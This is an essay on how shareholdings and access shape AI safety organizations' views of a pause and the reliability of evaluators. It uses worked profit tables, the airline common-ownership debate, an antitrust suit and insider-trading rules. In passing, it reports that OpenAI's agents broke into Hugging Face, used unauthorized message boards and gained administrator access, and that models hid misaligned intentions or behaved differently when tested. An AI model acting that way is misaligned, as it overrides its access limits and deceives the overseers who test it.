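An organization with holdings across the whole AI sector has a financial reason to oppose a rule that lowers the value of every AI company, and its loss is no smaller if business shifts between labs. In the earlier example, the endowment spread across the sector lost $3 million whether the rule affected every company equally or mostly spared lab A.

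If customers kept paying during a pause, a safety organization that owns AI index funds could end up richer, even though by the reasoning above it should be among the last to call for one. A pause would let the labs stop spending so heavily to outdo one another. For the owner of a single lab, that spending is necessary to stay competitive, but for an owner of all the labs, much of it is money that one of their companies spends to take customers from another.

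### Why an owner of every competitor may want less competition

Economists call it common ownership when one investor owns shares in competing companies. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2017), in *Anti-Competitive Effects Of Common Ownership*, explain its effect with two companies of equal size. If company A undercuts company B's price, A may gain enough customers to profit. But the average market price falls, so B's owner loses more than A's owner gains. An investor with equal stakes in both would earn most if they behaved like divisions of a monopoly.

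Azar and colleagues tested the theory on US airlines, where each route is a separate market with public data on fares. The standard measure of market concentration adds up the squares of the companies' market shares. They used a version that also accounts for shared ownership. For each pair of airlines on a route, it multiplies the two market shares by a measure of how much the airlines' owners overlap, then adds the results to the standard figure.

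Fares on the average route were about 3% to 7% higher than they would have been under separate ownership. That is a large effect in an industry whose average net profit margin was 4% in 2015. A second test used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival investment manager, Barclays Global Investors. Airline shares were a small part of either firm's portfolio, so the deal changed the overlap between airlines' owners for reasons unrelated to fares. This test implied that common ownership raised fares by 10% to 12%, and that the acquisition itself added about half a percent.

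Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone (2022), in *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry*, reexamined the evidence and rejected that conclusion. The combined measure includes both market shares and ownership, and they found that its link to fares came from the market shares. Azar and colleagues replied in *A Refutation of 'Common Ownership Does Not Have Anti-Competitive Effects'* that their critics' test was supposed to hold market shares fixed but didn't. The ownership measure in that test was strongly negatively correlated with market shares because the data don't cover every airline on every route in every period.

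Even if the effect is real, it may not apply to the most diversified investors. *Revisiting the Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* found that fares rose with common ownership within the airline industry but fell with common ownership across industries. Ownership by BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest index fund managers, was associated with lower fares. One explanation is that an investor with holdings across the economy also owns companies that buy plane tickets. Similarly, a fund that tracks the whole stock market owns banks and retailers that pay for AI, so it has less to gain from weak competition among labs than a fund that holds only AI companies.

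The airline dispute is mostly about whether companies act on their shareholders' common interest. A small nonprofit could never make two labs compete less, and Azar and colleagues found an effect only from large, long-term shareholders. But a nonprofit with stakes in both labs would still gain financially if they competed less, and that could influence its view of a pause. The size of that gain matters more for judging its advocacy than who is right about airlines.

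### A joint pause with two labs

Suppose two labs each have $50 billion in annual revenue and spend $30 billion of it on computing, their only cost. Their suppliers keep half of that spending as profit and spend the other half on wages, materials and electricity. Each lab then makes a profit of $20 billion, the suppliers together make $30 billion, and the sector as a whole makes $70 billion.

A joint pause then cuts each lab's computing bill to $10 billion. Some customers would pay less for models that have stopped improving, so the outcome depends on how much revenue the labs lose. The table shows three possibilities, in billions of dollars.

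| | No pause | Pause, each lab earns 45 | Pause, each lab earns 40 | Pause, each lab earns 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs' profit | 40 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Suppliers' profit | 30 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Change for an owner of everything | – | +10 | 0 | −10 |

If revenue falls to $45 billion, the labs gain $30 billion and the suppliers lose $20 billion, which leaves an owner of everything $10 billion ahead. The break-even point is $40 billion. More generally, someone who owns the same fraction of every company gains from a pause if:

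Fall in revenue < fall in computing spending × (1 − suppliers' profit margin)

Here each lab cuts spending by $20 billion and the suppliers' margin is 50%, so each lab's revenue can fall by up to $10 billion before someone who owns the whole sector loses money. If the margin were 75%, the limit would be $5 billion. For someone who owned both labs and no suppliers, it would be $20 billion per lab. Someone who owned only suppliers would lose money regardless of the labs' revenue.

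How a sector-wide holding is divided between labs and suppliers therefore matters more for a pause than for a rating. In the first case, an investor with 1% of everything would gain $100 million, but one with 1% of the labs and 2% of the suppliers would lose $100 million. Until Anthropic listed in November 2026, index funds could buy shares in its chip suppliers but not in Anthropic, so many were weighted toward the suppliers.

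The reversal also depends on the type of rule. A cap on training runs reduces what labs spend on competing with one another. Compulsory audits add a cost without reducing that spending, so they give a sector-wide holder no offsetting gain. An organization with a sector-wide holding could have a financial reason to support a pause and oppose audits, even though a pause is far more drastic.

### The growth that a pause delays

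Profits in a single year are a poor guide to share prices, because investors also pay for the growth they expect later. A simple formula for the value of a business whose profits grow steadily is:

Value = next year's profit ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)

The discount rate is the yearly return that investors demand for waiting and taking risks. With a discount rate of 10% and growth of 5%, the sector in the example is worth 70 ÷ 0.05, or $1,400 billion.

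Suppose the pause lasts one year, the sector earns $80 billion that year instead of $70 billion, and it then resumes growing from where it left off. The sector's value today is (80 + 1,400) ÷ 1.10, or about $1,345 billion. An investor who owns the whole sector loses about 4% despite the higher profit. The labs lose about 1% of their value and the suppliers nearly 8%. If investors had expected growth of 8% instead of 5%, the sector would lose 7%.

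On these figures, the usual assumption about sector-wide holders is right, and the suppliers bear most of the loss. The faster investors expect AI to grow, the harder it is for savings on computing to make up for a delay.

An investor who owns the whole sector could still gain from a pause if it lowered, by more than about four percentage points, the chance of a disaster that would wipe out the sector's value. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet and doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such an event might qualify, at least in part. Two investors with identical portfolios could therefore have opposite financial interests in a pause if one shares that fear and the other dismisses it.

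### How share prices reacted to calls for a slowdown

Amodei published that essay on Saturday, September 12, 2026, and the heads of rival labs backed him the same day. There appears to be no formal study yet of how share prices responded, but the prices for Monday, September 14, are on record.

Chip companies fell. Nvidia closed down 3.36%, losing about $177 billion in market value, according to 第一财经's *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026). Broadcom lost 4.77%, Micron 5.25% and AMD 4.4%, while the Nasdaq fell only 0.56%. Several of the chipmakers' biggest customers rose. Roytburg (2026) reported in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* that Alphabet was up almost 2% that morning, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, although Amazon was down about 1.6%.

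Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, gave Roytburg an explanation much like the two-lab example. He argued that if AI progress slows, the big cloud companies can stop building data centers and collect the returns on those they already have. Their cash flow would rise, while companies such as Nvidia would lose orders.

A holder of both groups would probably have lost money that day. If the spread endowment had split its $24 million of supplier shares equally among Nvidia, Broadcom, Micron and AMD, those shares would have fallen 4.4%, a loss of about $1.1 million. Its $36 million in labs would have had to rise 3% to make up for that, and none of the big customers Roytburg listed rose that much.

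This is weak evidence about the labs themselves, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares at the time. The nearest substitute is SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors. Its shares fell 10% in Tokyo, according to 凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026). That counts against the idea that labs gain from a slowdown, but SoftBank also has large interests in chips and data centers, so the fall doesn't isolate investors' view of OpenAI.

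Other news was also bad for shares. Roytburg noted that oil had climbed above $108 a barrel, that the yield on ten-year US government bonds had touched 5%, and that investors expected an interest rate rise that week. Nvidia had been falling before the essay appeared. It lost 8.32% over the five trading days to September 14, so it had already dropped about 5% by the previous Friday. Some of that earlier fall may reflect the same worry, since the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned that week with a public warning about AI. Luria doubted that any slowdown was real, because no lab had announced a halt in training.

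Research on regulatory news is slightly more advanced. *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), an International Monetary Fund working paper, examined share prices around April 2021, when the European Union proposed its AI Act. Companies with both a deeper EU presence and faster hiring for AI earned higher returns on the announcement. The researchers' explanation is that experience with EU rules helps a company cope with new ones. Because the finding compares companies with each other, it is more useful to a single-lab holder than to a sector-wide one, who needs to know whether the sector's total value rose or fell.

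Regulatory news may also reassure investors. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, which draws on 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles, interprets heavy coverage in its governance-related category as a sign of clearer rules and less uncertainty about policy. Shares could even rise on news of a moderate law that raises costs, if investors had feared a harsher one. Borri and colleagues found gains around model releases, which suggests that news of slower progress should hurt AI-exposed companies, but they didn't test this.

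### Who gains from each kind of pause

A pause can also change which lab is ahead, and the interests of single-lab holders diverge on this. In a new version of the example, lab A leads with revenue of $60 billion and lab B follows with $40 billion. Each still spends $30 billion on computing. Without a pause, the labs have a 40% chance of swapping places over the coming year, so expected revenue is $52 billion for A and $48 billion for B.

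The table compares four pauses with that starting point. A lab that pauses spends $10 billion. If only one lab pauses, most of its customers move to the other lab, which raises its spending to $40 billion to serve them, and total revenue falls by 5%. If both pause, total revenue falls by 10%. The table's figures are invented changes in one year's profit, in billions of dollars.

| Kind of pause | Owner of leader A | Owner of follower B | Owner of suppliers | Owner of everything |
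|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pauses alone | −17 | +22 | −5 | 0 |
| B pauses alone | +23 | −18 | −5 | 0 |
| Both pause, and B can still overtake | +15 | +15 | −20 | +10 |
| Both pause, and the ranking freezes | +22 | +8 | −20 | +10 |

A pause by one lab is very costly for that lab's owner but hardly matters to an owner of the whole sector. A joint pause that cuts revenue by 10% benefits the owners of both labs. If the pause also freezes the labs' ranking, the leader's owner gains $7 billion more and the follower's owner gains $7 billion less, while the owner of the whole sector has no reason to care which lab stays ahead. If revenue fell by 30% instead, a pause that froze the ranking would still earn the leader's owner $10 billion, but the follower's owner would gain nothing and the owner of the whole sector would lose $10 billion.

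Whether a pause preserves the ranking of AI developers can depend on its design. If the law forbids any model more capable than today's best, the leader has to stop, but followers can keep working until they reach the same level. A rule that lets every lab improve by the same percentage each year would instead preserve the leader's advantage. Dan Ives, another analyst Roytburg cites, argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up.

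Owners of existing labs also share an interest in limiting new competition, which the table leaves out. A pause may keep new competitors from starting, and even the broadest fund can't own a company that doesn't exist yet. So a sector-wide holder that is neutral among today's labs still has a financial reason to favor them over future ones.

### The labs' conditional support

By July 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute pointed out that these endorsements came with heavy conditions. Well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on verifiable terms. Nobody had defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it, or who would decide. Lawfare quotes Anthropic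 as saying it expected to hold back its own work if its closest rivals did the same and outsiders could verify it.

The table shows why a lab would insist on such conditions. If A pauses, B's owner gains $22 billion if B races and only $15 billion if B pauses too. If A races, B's owner loses $18 billion if B pauses alone. Racing is better for B's owner in both cases, although both labs' owners would be better off with a joint pause than with none. Verification matters because each lab therefore has a reason to cheat. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the same comparison.

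When Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped their pledges to pause on their own, they moved from the kind of pause that costs a lab's owners the most money to one that might enrich them. But this change is poor evidence of motive, because someone concerned only with safety could make it too. A lab that pauses alone may fall behind without making anyone safer.

Labs do sometimes pause on their own. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused its model training, and Axios reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, then said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". But OpenAI was responding to a security failure at one company, so the pause is only weak evidence that a lab would hold back for long while its rivals advanced.

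On July 28, employees of several labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. A wish to freeze the ranking does not easily explain support from Meta, which was well behind the leaders. A shared interest in spending less on the race could explain it, and so could sincere fear. Many of the signers presumably own shares in their employers, so they may have stood to lose money if investors reacted badly.

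Amodei's September essay proposed a slowdown in three steps. Anthropic committed to the first, which gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to the company to check its safety practices. In the second, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third would extend coordination to authoritarian governments. He wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

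In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), the communication scholar Dave Karpf found the timing convenient, because Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and about to sell shares to the public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. His point matches the last row of the table, in which the leader's owner gains most from freezing the ranking. Yet Anthropic's one firm commitment, the evaluators, would raise its costs and could expose its faults whether or not its rivals did the same. Talk of a slowdown could also frighten investors before the share sale, so the timing does not look ideal for Anthropic.

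In November, Amodei went further on legislation but rejected a complete halt. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposed laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. A general endorsement of speed limits doesn't settle their commercial effect, which depends on the details. Limits that held every lab to the same rate of improvement would tend to preserve Anthropic's lead, while limits that stopped only labs that had reached a certain level would make Anthropic one of the first affected.

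### The antitrust suit and the request for a waiver

The savings that make a joint pause attractive to labs also make it legally risky. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. In his September essay, Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support and asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think the labs needed to wait for an exemption or a new law before starting work.

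Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on September 18. Stan (2026) noted in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's request and Altman's reply. The plaintiffs allege that the labs agreed to progress more slowly than competition would have required, which would make subscriptions less valuable. In the two-lab example, each lab cuts its computing bill by two thirds but loses only a tenth of its revenue, so customers pay almost as much for models that improve more slowly.

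The plaintiffs accept that a lab may slow down on its own. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they oppose replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". They don't object to labs asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption. By the figures above, they would allow a unilateral pause, which costs a lab's owners $17 billion or $18 billion, and forbid a joint one, which earns them money. That protects customers from a cartel, but without the government, labs couldn't arrange a pause that rivals can't exploit.

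Whether the labs have agreed to anything is open to dispute. Their leaders publicly supported a proposal, and Luria's doubt that anyone was slowing down would help the defense. The suit may still discourage labs from discussing a pause. Lawfare argues that uncertainty about antitrust law already deters cooperation on safety and that the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause.

Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reported that President Trump rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators in October for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration called this request "moat-digging", accusing the companies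 of trying to protect their position by building barriers against newcomers.

Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The breadth of any exemption matters when judging the organizations that support it. Labs would have little chance to profit from permission to compare safety tests, but permission to limit computing budgets together would give them the savings in the example, and a safety organization that owned several labs would share in these. If that organization also helped broker the agreement, critics could portray it as a shareholder arranging for its own companies to compete less.

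### Checking an organization's position

Judging an organization's position on a pause requires knowing what it or its funder owns, because "sector-wide" is too vague to predict that position. If most of the holding is in chipmakers, a pause would probably cost the organization money, so its support for one is good evidence that it is putting its mission first. If most of the holding is in labs, supporting a pause could be consistent with its financial interests.

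It also helps to separate an organization's view on whether to have a pause from its view on how to design one, because a pause affects the value of the whole sector, while its design can favor one lab over another. A group with a stake in the leading lab has a financial reason to prefer equal speed limits to a fixed ceiling on capabilities, and a group with a stake in a follower has a financial reason to prefer the ceiling. A group with a sector-wide stake gains nothing by favoring either design, so a strong view about the design is more likely to reflect its judgment of the risks.

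Conditional support for a pause is weak evidence of anything, because an organization that doesn't expect every country to join can endorse a pause on that condition at no cost to its portfolio. Its support carries more weight if it specifies what would trigger the pause, how long it would last and who would enforce it, or if it backs a bill that could pass.

The best test of an organization's position on a pause may be what it wants labs to do with the money they save. Amodei argued that labs must use the extra time for safety work. Suppose a pause required each lab in the first example to spend its whole $20 billion saving on computing for safety research. The suppliers would lose nothing, but if revenue fell to $45 billion, each lab would be $5 billion worse off than without a pause. An owner of everything would lose $10 billion instead of gaining $10 billion. A holder who supports this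 condition gives up the profit that would otherwise make its support for a pause suspect.

Opposition to a pause should be judged with the same care. An organization with index funds may oppose one because it fears China would take the lead or thinks a pause would delay medical advances. Those are serious arguments, and owning the funds doesn't make them wrong. A reader can ask whether the organization also opposes measures that would address its stated objection. An organization worried about China, for example, should be more open to a pause that China has verifiably joined. If it opposes that pause too and has no other reason to offer, the value of its shares becomes a more plausible explanation.

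## Handling access to models and confidential information

Anyone can judge a bill or a proposed pause from public documents, but an outside researcher who wants to study an unreleased model needs the lab's permission. The researcher may also need the lab to switch off the model's safety filters, share internal records of its behavior, pay for a lot of computing, and have its staff answer questions.

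Labs give outside evaluators different levels of access to their models. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked labs to report the highest level of access that any outside evaluator had received before a model's release. OpenAI said it had provided a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Google DeepMind said it had switched off only the filters relevant to each evaluator's subject. Both let evaluators send more queries than ordinary customers can, up to a cap.

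AI labs mostly give outside evaluators access voluntarily. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, has acknowledged that labs have no legal duty to provide the access that safety testing requires, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. A lab can refuse access, limit it, or decline to renew it after a report it dislikes. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risks from AI agents they use internally. A company could drop out without METR announcing it, so readers can't tell whether another company took part and left. METR acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected the assessment's design.

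### How owning shares changes the work

An evaluator that owns shares in lab A might study A more gently, for example by choosing easier tests or accepting a redaction it would have fought at another lab. It might also study A more often, which can help A even if the tests are hard, because raters give labs credit for allowing outside evaluation. Two of the six indicators in the institute's risk assessment domain concern outside review and testing, and OpenAI leads that domain partly because it works with a wide range of testers. If the evaluator had time for only one project, it could improve A's grade by choosing A and telling lab B it was too busy.

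Evaluators do turn work down for ordinary reasons. OpenAI told the institute that METR had early access to its model GPT-5.5 but chose not to evaluate it directly, because METR was short of capacity and was already running a broader pilot with OpenAI. That explanation is believable, but an evaluator with a stake in a rival developer could give the same one, and outsiders would struggle to check it.

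Lab B may also refuse to work with an evaluator that owns part of A, because B's confidential information might reach A and the evaluator would gain if its findings hurt B. The evaluator would then have inside information about A but only public documents about B. This could hurt A in a comparison, because the evaluator has seen faults in A that the public hasn't, or help it, because B's safeguards may look weaker on paper than they are.

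An evaluator that owns no shares still has a reason to be lenient with a lab if it wants to be invited back. The table compares the two incentives for an evaluator with access to labs A and B but not lab C.

| A finding that would hurt | Wants continued access to A and B | Owns shares in A | Owns the whole sector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | Reason to soften it | Reason to soften it | Little reason either way |
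| Lab B | Reason to soften it | Reason to stress it | Little reason either way |
| Lab C | No reason either way | Reason to stress it | Little reason either way |
| Every lab | Reason to soften it | Reason to soften it | Reason to soften it |

Comparing an evaluator's work on A with its work on B is the best way to tell whether its shares in A or its wish for access is biasing its judgment. If both labs grant similar access and the evaluator is consistently kinder to A for similar faults, the wish for access can't explain the difference. If it is equally kind to A and B but harsh about C, access is the more likely cause, and selling the shares wouldn't help.

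Access to models probably influences most evaluators more than shareholdings do. In the earlier example, a report that raised A's value by 0.01% added $6,000 to a $60 million endowment. In six days of work at OpenAI in 2026, investigators from METR and Redwood Research used free computing credits worth about $400,000. The comparison is imperfect because the investigators used the credits on the investigation and couldn't have spent them on salaries. But an evaluator that loses a lab's cooperation may also lose a whole line of research.

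### The OpenAI investigation

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, to examine what the agents had done. Greenblatt worked on the investigation under contract to METR. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation.

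| | What OpenAI provided | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six days at its offices, over three visits | The original plan was for two days |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board | No direct access to OpenAI's systems, though the team could request more data |
| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, to help analyze the records | No use of the research model behind most of the attack |
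| Staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers | None stated |
| Questions | Seven agreed questions | OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes were out of scope |
| Publication | A report under the investigators' names | OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information |

OpenAI also chose the period the investigation covered, June 26 to July 13. By OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its systems after July 13. The investigators could therefore report on what the agents did to another company but not on much of what they did to OpenAI. OpenAI said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to the software hosting the message board then, and July 13 because that was the date of the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face. These limits are reasonable for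 a study of one attack, but they also excluded some potentially embarrassing events.

METR had previously called for outside experts in such investigations to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI didn't let the team run the main model, which it said its own researchers couldn't use either, and the investigation's scope excluded how the behavior arose in training.

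METR took no payment, and it wrote that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. In a footnote, METR wrote that its work depends on strong relationships with companies, and that the investigators knew their report might discourage labs from inviting outsiders in future. These considerations affected some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its substantive conclusions. This is direct evidence that the wish for access, which is separate from any shareholding, can influence a report.

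The disclosure also gives a public-interest reason for restraint, which is that the public would know less if a harsh report led every lab to keep its next incident secret. An evaluator can sincerely hold that view and still benefit from it, so readers can't easily tell whether METR's concern is for future investigations or for its own access.

In a forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one reader criticized OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted labs to grant the access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates crashes, and wanted a law to compel them if they refused. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back. The return visits mattered because the first set of about 285 transcripts,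 which came from a search for signs of the intrusion, had gaps, as the investigators reported. OpenAI then provided 1,196 transcripts, some already in the first set, from agents that had used the message board. But OpenAI gave this access voluntarily, and another lab could refuse.

### Redwood's funding and the Anthropic connection

Redwood's main known funder is Coefficient Giving, whose main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic. So someone who helped investigate OpenAI came from an organization whose funding comes indirectly from people with a stake in OpenAI's closest rival.

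Redwood depends heavily on a few large grants. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found in Redwood's tax filings that its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while it spent $2.9 million. At that rate of spending, the $36.6 million that Coefficient awarded in November 2025 would last more than 12 years, though Redwood has probably grown since.

Longterm Wiki estimates that Moskovitz invested $20 million to $50 million in Anthropic's first two funding rounds and now owns 0.8% to 2.5% of the company, worth $3 billion to $9 billion at its January 2026 valuation. He moved $500 million of that stake to a nonprofit in November 2025. A 0.8% stake would be worth about $18 billion at the early December price, not accounting for shares Anthropic has issued since. That is more than twice what Coefficient has directed to all causes since 2014. The estimate is weak evidence because it comes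 from a wiki and its range is wide, but the stake could now be a large part of the couple's wealth, even though their earlier giving came mostly from their Facebook wealth.

A stake in Anthropic would give Redwood a reason to be hard on OpenAI. The report contains damaging findings, including that roughly 700 agents took part in the attack. But the investigators also thank OpenAI for its openness and call the exercise an excellent precedent, which fits a wish for more access better than a wish to help Anthropic. Coefficient made its grant eight months before the attack, so the grant can't have been a reward for the report. The two investigators from outside Redwood worked for METR. OpenAI chose the team and presumably could have found out who funded Redwood, so it probably wasn't very worried about bias in favor of a rival.

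Redwood's funding ties it indirectly to Anthropic's success, but that isn't evidence that the tie changed a finding. A fairer test would be for the same people to investigate a comparable incident at Anthropic on the same terms, so that readers could compare the two reports.

Redwood also has more direct ties to Anthropic. Its home page, *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems*, says that it advises both Anthropic and Google DeepMind on risks from misaligned AI. These working relationships may matter more than the source of Redwood's grant, since advisory board members in the FDA study had much higher odds of favoring a company than members with financial ties in general. Of the six recent blog posts on the page, two examine OpenAI's monitoring of its agents and one questions how Google DeepMind trains its models. None of the summaries criticizes Anthropic, but the sample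 is tiny, and OpenAI had just had a major incident. The page also prominently features an older study, conducted with Anthropic, which found that Anthropic's model Claude sometimes hid misaligned intentions. Redwood questions Google DeepMind while advising it, which suggests that working with a lab doesn't always stop Redwood from scrutinizing it publicly.

Redwood may become more dependent on Anthropic's share price. Smith describes Coefficient as a favorite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be a main channel for their giving. TNW reported that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." That has been true so far, given where most of Coefficient's money has come from, but it may become less accurate if those executives start giving through it.

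### What labs disclose about their evaluators

Question 17 of the Future of Life Institute's survey asked labs whether, before releasing their latest model, they had commissioned tests for dangerous capabilities from organizations with no financial or governance ties to them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta said they had, and the Chinese developer Z.ai said it had not. The other four companies in the index didn't return the survey.

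In Question 18, the institute asked the labs to describe each evaluator's independence. The only published answers are from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI said that METR and two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, had no financial ties, governance ties or material commercial dependency. For Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio, it claimed only that they had no governance ties, so those three may not count as independent by the institute's definition. OpenAI also named Gray Swan and FAR.AI as testers of its safeguards but didn't classify their ties.

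Google DeepMind said in general terms that it checks each evaluator's independence and pays evaluators for their time, whatever they conclude. It didn't say which of the evaluators it named (Apollo, Dreadnode and Vaultis) depend on it for much of their income.

Meta's answer to Question 17 shows why the missing answers matter. Meta named Scale AI as one of its outside testers, and in 2025 it bought about 49% of Scale AI. This tie is far more direct than Redwood's and goes in the opposite direction, because the lab owns part of the evaluator.

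OpenAI said that neither it nor the evaluators regard free computing credits as a financial incentive, since evaluators use them mainly for the evaluations. That reasoning is fair for credits they would otherwise never need. But METR says it also uses free tokens from companies for research and engineering, so some of those tokens may replace computing it would have had to buy.

The questions also cover only an evaluator's independence from the lab that commissioned it, so OpenAI could answer them fully without mentioning an evaluator's stake in Anthropic. And once a lab's shares trade publicly, the lab often won't know who owns them. The institute would have to ask evaluators directly about their shares, including shares in other labs.

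### The evaluators' own rules

METR has stricter funding rules than most. It doesn't accept money from AI companies or donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". That wording should also cover a grant that an Anthropic employee recommends from a donor-advised fund, but it doesn't mention early investors or former employees who kept their shares. METR's funders include donors who follow the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Jaan Tallinn backs, so METR may also have an indirect stake in Anthropic.

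METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose any that remain in the relevant report. Its public summary leaves the details to a separate policy and has no specific rule on staff shareholdings. Redwood's home page has no rule on payment or staff shareholdings, though Redwood may have an internal one. METR now lists Greenblatt among its technical staff, so METR's rules presumably apply to him.

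Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, generally asks the labs it evaluates to pay a fair market price, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses payment that depends on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from those labs. Anyone with a financial interest in a lab must recuse themselves from evaluating it.

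Apollo's recusal rule explicitly covers shares, but as worded it wouldn't stop someone who owns Anthropic shares from evaluating OpenAI. That person would gain if OpenAI did badly, so the rule should also cover interests in close competitors. Apollo's published norms also don't specify what happens if Apollo itself or one of its main funders owns the shares.

An evaluator paid by a lab also has a reason to keep that lab happy if it wants another contract. METR avoids this by refusing payment, but it still needs the lab's cooperation.

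### Insider trading after a stock market listing

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 created a legal problem for any evaluator that holds its shares. If an evaluator learns that an unreleased Anthropic model has failed a safety test and that its launch may be delayed, selling the shares before the public finds out could be a crime.

The main US rule is Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It forbids people to trade on material nonpublic information in breach of a duty of trust or confidence. People outside a company can have this duty too. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court accepted that the rule could cover a lawyer who had used a client's confidential takeover plans to buy shares in the target. Under a later SEC rule, agreeing to keep information confidential is enough to create the duty, so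 an evaluator that signs a confidentiality agreement with a lab will usually have that duty.

Information is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an uncertain event, courts weigh both its probability and the size of its effect. Suppose the failed test creates a 30% chance of a delay that would lower Anthropic's price by 10%. The expected fall is 3%, or $1.8 million on a $60 million holding, and a court could well find that material. A minor result is less likely to be material, particularly if it only confirms a known risk. Gadinis (2026), a Berkeley Law professor, noted that Anthropic's prospectus already warns that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, so one more example of that would probably not be material.

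A workable restriction starts with a confidential list of shares that the organization and its staff may not trade. A lab's shares go on the list when talks about access begin, because even the reason for the request may be sensitive. They come off after the findings are public and the market has had time to absorb them, often two full trading days. If OpenAI had been a listed company during the 2026 investigation, the restriction would have begun by July 29, when the two sides agreed on terms. The report came out on August 26, so the organization and its staff could have traded the shares again on August 31.

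Redactions make it harder to decide when a trading restriction should end. The METR team still knew things that OpenAI had removed from the report. Even after publication, an evaluator isn't free to trade if any of the unpublished information it holds is material, so someone has to check this before lifting the restriction. An evaluator with continuous access to a lab may never be free to trade.

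To avoid trading on confidential information, an organization can let an outside manager make its investment decisions and keep the manager away from the researchers. It can also rely on SEC rules, which protect an organization if the person who made the trade didn't know the confidential information and the organization had reasonable procedures to prevent misuse. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes a system that could help keep such information from whoever makes the trades. The system has six levels of confidentiality and restricts details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved.

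The other way is a written trading plan. An organization that has no inside information can commit in advance to selling, say, 10,000 shares a month, and can keep selling even if it later learns something confidential. Under SEC rules, an outside shareholder must wait 30 days after adopting the plan before the first sale. The plan must be in place before an evaluation starts, so an evaluator that expects gifts of Anthropic shares in 2027 should arrange it early.

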